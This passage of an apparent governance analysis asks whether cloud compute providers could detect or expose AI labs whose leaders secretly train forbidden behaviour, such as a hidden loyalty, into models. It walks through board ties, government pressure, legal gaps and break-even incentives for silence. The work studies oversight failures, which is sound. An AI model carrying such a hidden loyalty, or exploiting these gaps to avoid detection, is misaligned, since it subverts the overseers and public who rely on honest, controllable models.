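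The dispute is therefore evidence of how a provider's leaders may choose sides, but not of collusion to break training rules. If a board dismissed a chief executive over a forbidden training run and showed the provider proof, the provider might respond very differently. But its leaders would also hear from the chief executive, whom they might know far better than they know the directors. Nadella backed Altman without learning what the board thought he had done. A provider that waited for an explanation before offering jobs would leave the board in a much stronger position.

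### Shared directors, observers and embedded staff

A shared director is a weaker link between two companies than a shared chief executive, because a director has only one vote among several and does not manage the staff. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. For a time after the November dispute, Microsoft also had an observer who could attend OpenAI's board meetings but not vote.

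US law restricts some of these ties. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a competition law, bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size, with exceptions where they compete for only a small part of their sales. It does not stop a lab from sharing a director with a company that only rents it chips, but it may well apply to the largest providers, because they also sell AI models. The section does not mention board observers, and its purpose is to protect competition, not to keep a provider independent enough to report a lab.

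Removing a shared director might even do some harm, because someone who hears about both businesses could notice that a lab's account of its training did not match the compute the provider was supplying. The harm is probably small, since boards discuss strategy and finance and would rarely hear about a short fine-tuning job.

The provider's staff who work inside the lab are more likely to see such a job. Nadella's testimony showed that agreements with OpenAI gave Microsoft the right to place 20 full-time employees there and, later, one for every ten OpenAI employees. At a lab with 4,000 employees, that ratio would allow 400. These employees could be valuable witnesses if they reported to someone independent, but their managers work for Nadella.

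Microsoft also had a good deal of formal power over OpenAI without a director on its board, so checking only the list of directors would have missed it. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of OpenAI's outside investors, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block a merger or a change of structure by itself. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but also that its approval rights covered the 2025 reorganisation.

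### How Anthropic divides control

Two groups hold the formal power at Anthropic, and neither includes its compute providers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a different share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust is supposed to keep the company to its public mission, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

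The founders decide by majority how to use their share, so four of the seven are enough. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary public shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days. Lichtenberg (2026) sets out these rules in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* and notes that four of the trust's five seats were filled in October. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

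None of these people has to approve a training run. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose most of the directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide what to train. Some people belong to more than one of these groups. Dario Amodei is a founder, the chief executive and a director, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan is chief science officer.

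The number of people who would have to agree to a breach therefore depends on what they want to do. For a small fine-tuning run, a chief executive might need only a few employees or AI agents to carry it out. If someone at the provider notices the job or a regulator asks about it, one senior executive at the provider may be enough to keep that company silent. At SpaceX, Musk could both order the run and decide to keep it quiet, while a lab that rents from a separate company would need at least one leader at each company to agree.

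Many more people become involved if the breach comes to light and the chief executive wants to stay. At Anthropic, the directors whom the trust elected could dismiss the chief executive against the founders' wishes if they had enough votes. Before the company listed its shares, they may not have had enough. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those was vacant, so it had elected only three of the six serving directors. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could have needed support from one of the other three, unless the chief executive had to stand aside.

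Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust itself. The trust agreement was not public when loops described the structure in October, so outsiders could not check how such a vote would work.

Even with a full board, the trust's directors could face the problem that OpenAI's directors had in 2023. Amazon or Google could offer jobs and chips to a dismissed chief executive and the staff who wanted to follow, without needing any votes at Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with Anthropic's mission. The trust's directors formally can, but they would need most of the staff to accept their decision and the providers not to undermine it.

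### When the provider's leader is a rival

Musk's relationship with Anthropic is almost the opposite of Nadella's with Altman. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". In May SpaceX leased it all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 chips. SpaceX no longer needed the data centre for training Grok. Musk said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and been impressed.

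He then wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". SpaceX's press release had not mentioned such a right, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract did. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm.

This right would be a poor way to enforce training rules even if the contract contains it. It concerns what an AI does, but a forbidden training run, such as one that plants a secret loyalty, may cause no visible harm for years. Musk's statement also did not mention an independent judge or a process for Anthropic to answer an accusation.

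The ordinary notice period matters more, because SpaceX can use it without giving a reason. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and shows that the terms have changed since May. In June, either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. By October, the companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. Neither side could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. With the 90 days' notice, the earliest possible exit is around April 2027.

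Until then, SpaceX cannot use the notice clause to shut down a training run, and afterwards it would have to wait three months. The month-long run in the earlier example could finish well before the notice expired. A threat to end the lease might still deter Anthropic's leaders, because they would lose capacity they need to serve customers.

A provider led by a rival has much less reason to collude. SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, so it would not lose investment value by exposing a breach, and its own lab could gain customers if people stopped trusting Claude. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. In the break-even calculation, reporting might cost SpaceX very little or even earn it a profit.

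SpaceX's reliance on Anthropic's payments weakens this effect. One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. If the payments rose to $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, Anthropic's share would be about 49%. Other customers might take the chips, as SpaceX says, but finding enough to replace $37 billion a year could take time. Musk seemed unworried in November, when reports suggested that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027. He said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite to happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

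Personal hostility can also fade quickly. Musk called Anthropic evil in February and had become its compute provider by May, so an assessor who had relied on his dislike of the company would have had to redo the assessment. Axios quotes a market researcher, Ben Pouladian, who thought a shared rivalry with Altman had helped bring the two sides together.

A hostile provider might also misuse its power over a lab that has done nothing wrong. It might call an ordinary model harmful to damage a competitor, or threaten to withdraw chips unless the lab pays more. Musk had already said in May that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing became scarce, a reason unrelated to Anthropic's conduct. Regulators would therefore have reason to doubt an accusation from SpaceX, even a true one. Workload records could support the accusation, but SpaceX keeps those records and would gain if people believed it.

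A rival that found a real breach might not report it, and instead demand a higher rent or a promise not to compete for certain customers. Anthropic's leaders would then be making a side payment for silence, as they would with a friendly provider, except that the rival would have demanded it.

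## Checking whether a government could press both companies at once

A lab and its compute provider could both give in to a government that can threaten them both, even if they have different owners and their leaders dislike each other. Anyone who counts them as two separate checks assumes they would fail for unrelated reasons.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab's leaders will break a training rule, and a 10% chance that the provider will stay silent about it. If the two chances are independent, both things happen 1% of the time. Now add a 5% chance that the government wants the rule broken and can make both companies go along. The chance of a hidden breach becomes:

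0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%

Adding another provider with the same 10% chance of staying silent would cut the original 1% to 0.1%, but it would cut the 6% only to about 5.1%, because the government could press the extra provider too.

### The levers, and which of them can compel silence

The US government can reward or punish a lab and a cloud company in many of the same ways.

| Lever | What the government can do | Can it lawfully compel silence? |
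|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Give either company work, or take it away | Yes, about classified work the company has accepted |
| Procurement bans | Keep a company's products out of government systems and out of contractors' work on them | No |
| Export controls | Stop a company from giving foreign users access to a model or chip | Not by themselves |
| Emergency production powers | Make a company accept an order and put it ahead of other customers' | Not by themselves, but officials may classify the work |
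| Secrecy orders | Demand customer data and forbid the company to reveal the demand | Yes, about the demand |
| Favours | Speed up or delay permits, land and grid connections | No, though a company may keep quiet to stay in favour |

The FBI can use a national security letter, one kind of secrecy order, to demand certain customer records from a communications company and forbid the company to mention the demand. The company may consult a lawyer and ask a judge to lift the ban. But the FBI cannot use such a letter to order anyone to train a model, and the ban does not stop a provider from reporting a training run that its own engineers noticed.

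A government could hide much more with a classified contract. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A run that a lab carries out for its own purposes doesn't qualify. But if the government commissioned the run, it could classify the work, and staff at both companies who had signed secrecy agreements could be prosecuted for revealing it. They could still complain to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress.

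The same order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law. That limit helps if the run breaks a statute, but not if it breaks only a lab's own published policy, which is not law.

A government leaves the least evidence when it presses a company by granting or withholding favours. A provider building data centres needs permits and electricity, and SpaceX also needs launch licences. An official can delay any of these without giving an order that the company could challenge in court.

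### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used several of these levers against Anthropic, and for a time threatened its compute supply. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans applied to customers' use of the model, not to its training, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems.

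On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that he had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

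Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the announcement would have stopped them from renting chips to Anthropic, and Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power.

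Hegseth had no legal authority for so broad a ban, as the government later conceded. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* compared the ban to a 2018 law against the Chinese company Huawei. That law restricted what contractors could use even in their private business, but Congress had expressly authorised it. A president with the support of Congress might therefore be able to impose such a ban lawfully.

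The formal notice, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. On the same day, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban on contractors "by quietly declining" to give them future work. An unlawful threat can still work if companies fear that the government will deny them business without having to explain why.

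Anthropic lost the other case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second label by two votes to one on 25 September. That label rests on a broader law from 2018. The majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show bad motive, and that it was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

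On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Until it does, the second label stands. The ruling treats a lab's ordinary control over training as a possible security risk, so a future defence secretary could use the same reasoning against a lab that refused to train a model the way the government wanted.

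### How the cloud companies responded

Microsoft, Google and Amazon told customers that Claude would remain available outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the label and concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon. All three companies commented through spokespeople and published no statements of their own. Four technology trade associations later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

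The cloud companies partially resisted the order, ignoring the sweeping version and accepting the narrow one. Ignoring the sweeping version took some courage, since Hegseth had not withdrawn his announcement and his department could have taken its business elsewhere.

It was also the profitable choice. The Pentagon's main cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft share with Oracle. Anthropic has since committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon alone, which also owns a large part of Anthropic. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin, which depends on the Pentagon far more than on any AI lab, said at once that it would follow the government's direction and look for other models. It said it expected "minimal impacts" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). This suggests that an assessor should compare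 how much a provider earns from the government with how much it earns from the lab.

The episode is much weaker evidence about a forbidden training run. The government wanted the cloud providers to drop a lab, not to hide something for it, and the dispute was public. If officials asked a provider to keep quiet about a run that the lab also wanted, the provider would have a financial reason to obey, and customers and judges would not know there was anything to object to.

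Cloud companies have occasionally resisted the secrecy of government demands for data. In 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over court orders that stopped it from telling customers when the government had demanded their data. Microsoft had received nearly 2,600 such orders in 18 months, and about two-thirds had no end date. It dropped the case in 2017 after the department agreed to limit its use of them. Here too the company was protecting its business, because customers were less likely to trust a cloud company that secretly handed over their files.

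Labs can also give way when a competitor resists, so a government seeking a model does not need every lab to agree. Hours after the Pentagon punished Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified work. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It later had to amend the agreement, and Sam Altman admitted he had rushed it.

### Export controls and the cryptography request

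The government pressed Anthropic again in June, this time over security. The Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which forced a shutdown, came after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

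Two weeks later the government eased the ban but kept control over which companies could use the models. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let officials screen the users of its own new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Within a month, one government had decided who could use the newest models of two competing labs.

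Later in the year, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates these private talks to the summer and reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times had reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

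In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two labs said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, promptly told the government, and since consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". The labs had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause.

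None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. There was a good reason for secrecy, because publishing a weakness before people can replace the affected systems would help attackers. But the episode shows that one agency can bring rival labs into the same confidential arrangement, and that the arrangement can stay private for months. Google is both a lab and one of Anthropic's main compute providers, so officials were already discussing a secret with a lab and its provider. No report suggests that they discussed the supply of chips.

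### The telephone companies after 2001

The best historical case of a government secretly enlisting private companies began soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications and call records without the court orders that surveillance law normally required. The agency needed the telephone companies' help because the calls and emails ran through their networks. The public learned of the programme only when The New York Times revealed part of it in December 2005.

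In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA their customers' call records and that a smaller company, Qwest, had refused. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, said that Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority, and had turned the request down after learning that it had none and did not want to seek one.

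Nacchio later claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. He said this while defending himself against insider trading charges. A jury convicted him in 2007, and no court found that his claim was true. Qwest's refusal does show that a company could say no, but it achieved little, because the surveillance continued on other networks and Qwest did not expose it. Similarly, if a compute provider turned away a forbidden run, the lab might just take it to another provider.

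Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the companies. Surveillance law set minimum damages of $1,000 for each person affected, so ten million customers could have claimed $10 billion. In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the leading case against AT&T. He wrote that no reasonable company could have believed that surveillance on the alleged scale was legal.

Congress then removed the threat. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 required courts to dismiss such a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received written assurances that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. The attorney general could also have a case dismissed by certifying that the company had not helped, and could keep the reason secret. The act also barred state governments from investigating the companies. The judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2009, an appeals court upheld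 most of that decision in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

Supporters of the immunity argued, reasonably, that the companies had relied on official assurances during an emergency and might hesitate to help in the next one without protection. But a provider can act as a check only if it hesitates when a request looks unlawful.

A government that wants a compute provider to commit a breach can cancel the penalty afterwards. In the earlier example of a $1 billion side payment and a $10 billion fine, staying silent was profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 10%. If the provider expected a 50% chance that the government would cancel the fine, that threshold would rise to 20%. If it expected a 90% chance, staying silent would be profitable unless exposure was certain.

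The Defense Production Act already shields a company from damages and penalties for complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A president can also pardon executives for federal crimes, but not for state ones.

### When the enforcer is also the source of pressure

These cases create a dilemma because governments are also the most likely enforcers of training rules. No private body has the legal power to demand a cloud company's workload records, fine the company, or order it to switch off the chips. If providers refused to report to a government because it might misuse the information, a lab's leaders would have less to fear.

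There is a good case for trusting the government with this power. VandeHei judges that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the strongest models, and he thought it handled the cryptography findings sensibly. Elected officials also have a better claim to decide such matters than a lab's executives do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs Trump's policies, makes a related argument about the military. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a system that soldiers depend on. Forethought considers a lab executive more likely than a government official to be the beneficiary of a secret loyalty. Government enforcement is probably the most effective remedy available against an executive acting alone.

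The case against is that the officials who receive the provider's reports could be the same people who asked for the breach. A head of state might want a model that obeys one person, or a defence department might want one trained to ignore legal limits on the department. Secrecy makes this harder to detect. According to VandeHei, the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without explaining why it keeps this scrutiny hidden. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are enforcing a safety rule or bargaining for something else.

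Neither argument settles the matter, because one is about lab leaders who act for themselves and the other is about a government that wants the breach. A provider should therefore count as a weaker check if every body that can demand its records answers to the same president. It should count as a stronger check if a court, a legislature or a state regulator can also demand the records, or if someone keeps a copy of them in a second country.

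Courts are the most independent of the domestic bodies, but they are slow compared with a training run. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, which is fast for a court. The run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips, and a run a hundredth of that size takes just under three days on 10,000 chips. Anthropic was able to sue immediately because the government had announced its demands on social media. If the order had been secret and both companies had obeyed it, nobody would have brought the case.

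## Checking what law and contract now require of the provider

A court can act against a compute provider only if the provider has broken a law or a contract. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union impose duties on the companies that train models, and the United States has no equivalent federal law in force. A provider that helped a lab's leaders would mostly risk liability under older, more general laws, such as those against fraud or falsifying records.

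| | Must a provider watch or report a domestic lab's training? | Does helping the lab bring a penalty? | Does the law protect provider staff who speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No | Only under general criminal and securities law | In some cases, mainly reports of shareholder fraud |
| California | No | AI penalties apply only to developers | Probably, if they report a violation of law to a public body |
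| New York | No | AI penalties, from January 2027, apply only to developers | Mainly if the provider itself did wrong |
| European Union | No | AI Act fines for these models apply only to developers | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act |

### Duties to watch and report

The US government came closest to creating such a duty under the 2023 executive order. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the location and power of those clusters. The order also required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models, as Heim and colleagues describe. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The identity checks also rest on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still revive them. Even the full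 scheme would not have required an American cloud company to report what an American lab was training.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that only rents out the chips is not a frontier developer, however large the training run. Google and other providers that train such models have duties under the act, but only for their own models.

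The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, so the act would cover a short job that altered a model already above the threshold, but not the same job on a smaller model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the act's framework and reporting duties would not apply to them.

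A provider can voluntarily report a safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, because the act lets any member of the public do so. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. Most of the incidents the act lists involve harm that has already happened, so an unexplained training job would not count.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach. It too defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks,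 which must monitor their customers for money laundering, so it knows this kind of regulation well. But it would probably need a new statute to impose similar duties on cloud companies.

The EU AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model, so its duties on model providers fall on the lab, not the compute provider. A lab must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents from the lab, but the act gives it no matching power over a cloud company that only rented out the chips. The main duties apply to models that a lab offers in the EU, so they may not cover a model kept for internal use.

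Some laws require cloud companies to report their customers, and Heim and co-authors mention those on child sexual abuse material. US law requires an online service to report such material once it knows of it, but not to search for it. A similar rule for training runs would leave a provider free to avoid finding out about anything it would have to report.

### When a provider may not volunteer what it knows

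US law may forbid a provider from reporting a lab to the government on its own initiative. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits a company that sells computing services to the public from knowingly giving a government agency records about a customer unless an exception applies. The Act probably covers records of which chips a lab used and when.

The exceptions include the customer's consent, a valid legal demand, and an emergency in which someone may die or be seriously injured. A provider that noticed an undeclared job but saw no sign of immediate danger might not qualify for any of these. It could wait for a subpoena, but an agency that didn't know about the job would have no reason to send one.

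The act does not stop a company from giving a private body, such as an outside evaluator, records other than the contents of files, though a contract might. It may not apply at all to a data centre that serves a single lab, since that kind of data centre is not open to the public. No court appears to have decided how the act applies to records of AI training, so a cautious company lawyer would have good grounds to advise against disclosure.

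Congress could demand the records, which would give a provider a lawful reason to hand them over. A presidential order of November 2026 may make that harder. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that federal contractors must tell the administration about requests from Congress and withhold whatever it considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are federal contractors. Records of a lab's private training run should not be privileged, since the privilege protects the government's own deliberations, but records of a run the government asked for might be.

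### What a breach would cost the lab

Whether helping a lab is unlawful depends first on whether the lab has broken a law. California's SB 53 makes part of a lab's voluntary policy legally binding. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If it does not, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes, at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same cap for New York.

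Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose much larger fines on a lab, up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Zinner, and 3% of that alone would be about $489 million.

Training a secret loyalty into a model might not violate SB 53. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through certain weapons, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A model that obeys the developer's chief executive is arguably under the developer's control. The framework must also describe how the lab protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by insiders, but a chief executive could claim to have authorised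 the change.

The leaders could also change the framework first. A lab has 30 days to publish a major change and its reasons. The larger run in the earlier example takes about 29 days, so the leaders could weaken the rule, start the run, and announce the change the day after it finished. Staff and regulators would learn of the change too late to stop the run.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. The federal government might therefore be able to write a contract that requires a lab to train a model in a way that violates the lab's published framework.

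### The bills before Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and lists no later action. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place most of its duties on developers. The largest labs would have to hire a licensed evaluator and give it access to their records, staff and systems. The bill would not require a compute provider to open its own workload records to the evaluator. Auditors of a lab's framework could have no financial interest in the lab, which would disqualify Amazon from auditing Anthropic but would not stop it from supplying the chips.

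The bill would also make large developers register their owners. A private lab would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more, so OpenAI would have to name Microsoft. A listed lab would have to name only those who own at least 50%. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so it could leave out Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of it.

One clause would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development if the secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the lab, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and then acted "in concert or participation" with them in the suspended work. That would probably include a cloud company that learned of the order and kept running chips for that work.

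According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes. Fines for a 29-day run could reach $290 million, about 0.1% of the value of Amazon's holdings in Anthropic. Executives might fear the criminal penalty more. But the clause would apply only after the government discovered the danger and issued an order, so it would not punish a provider for hiding a run that nobody else knew about.

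According to the summary, the bill would also replace state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act where they regulate the same things it does. The summary lists no section on whistleblowers. General state laws, which a provider's staff depend on for protection, would remain in force.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. Its main terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), are that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, and that labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department would need a court order to block a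 model. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The paid auditors in Gujarat behaved much like this.

The duties in these accounts fall on labs and evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. That change would not create a duty for compute providers.

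### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A lab's leaders might, with the provider's help, break a published policy promising that the lab's models will never secretly favour its executives. A company may generally ignore or change its own policy, so the leaders may have committed no offence unless the promise is part of a framework that California enforces, or the lab used it to win money from customers or investors. If the leaders committed no offence, the provider cannot be guilty of aiding one.

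If the lab's leaders committed a federal crime, a prosecutor could charge the provider's executives with aiding it. The prosecutor would have to prove that the executives did something to help, that they meant the crime to succeed, and that they knew about it early enough to back out. Supplying the chips is clearly help, but knowledge is much harder to prove, especially if the executives had avoided asking what the job was for.

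Serving a wrongdoer in the ordinary way is not usually enough for civil liability either. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The companies had treated the group much like any other user. A provider that rented chips to a lab on normal terms and did not investigate further would make the same defence.

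A provider takes a greater legal risk when it lies or changes its records. These offences correspond to the more active forms of help:

- False statements: a person who knowingly and wilfully lies to a federal agency about something important can go to prison for up to five years. Staying silent is an offence only if the law required the person to speak.
- Falsified records: altering or destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not begun. Congress created this offence in 2002, after Arthur Andersen destroyed its Enron documents.
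- Conspiracy: two people commit a crime if they agree to obstruct a federal agency's lawful work by deceit and one of them acts on the agreement. Acquiescence is not conspiracy, because there is no agreement.

All three apply only where a federal agency has some authority over the matter. Since the 2023 order ended, labs have had no general duty to report their training runs to a federal agency, so there is no routine federal report for a provider to falsify.

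Fraud is probably the best charge for a secret loyalty, because a lab that sold the altered model as an ordinary one would be taking customers' money by deceiving them about what they were buying. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their own clouds, so a provider that knew about such a loyalty and kept selling the model could itself be guilty of fraud, not just of helping the lab. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the provider's executives knew.

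Investors have a related claim against a listed lab that lies to them about its safety practices, but a much weaker one against the provider. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that investors in the cable company Charter Communications could not sue two suppliers that had helped it inflate its revenue, because the investors had not relied on anything the suppliers told the market. The suppliers had overcharged Charter for television boxes and used the excess to buy advertising from it. The SEC can still sue a company that knowingly or recklessly helps another commit securities fraud.

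A provider's silence towards its own shareholders is fraud only if it makes something the company did tell them misleading, and if the executives intended to deceive or were reckless. Executives who knew of a breach and sold the lab's shares before the news came out would also risk prosecution for insider trading.

Shareholders might instead sue the provider's directors for failing to supervise the company. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, the shareholders would have to show bad faith, for example that the directors never tried to monitor a central legal risk or ignored clear warnings about it. The directors' duty is to supervise the company's own compliance with the law, and since no law requires a provider to monitor labs, they can lawfully choose not to. They may not knowingly break the law for profit, so they could act on the earlier break-even calculation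 only where silence was legal.

### Protection for the provider's staff

SB 53's whistleblower rules bar a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. The term means an employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so a provider's data-centre engineer who replaces chips would rarely qualify. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with giving staff a secure way to raise concerns and telling them their rights.

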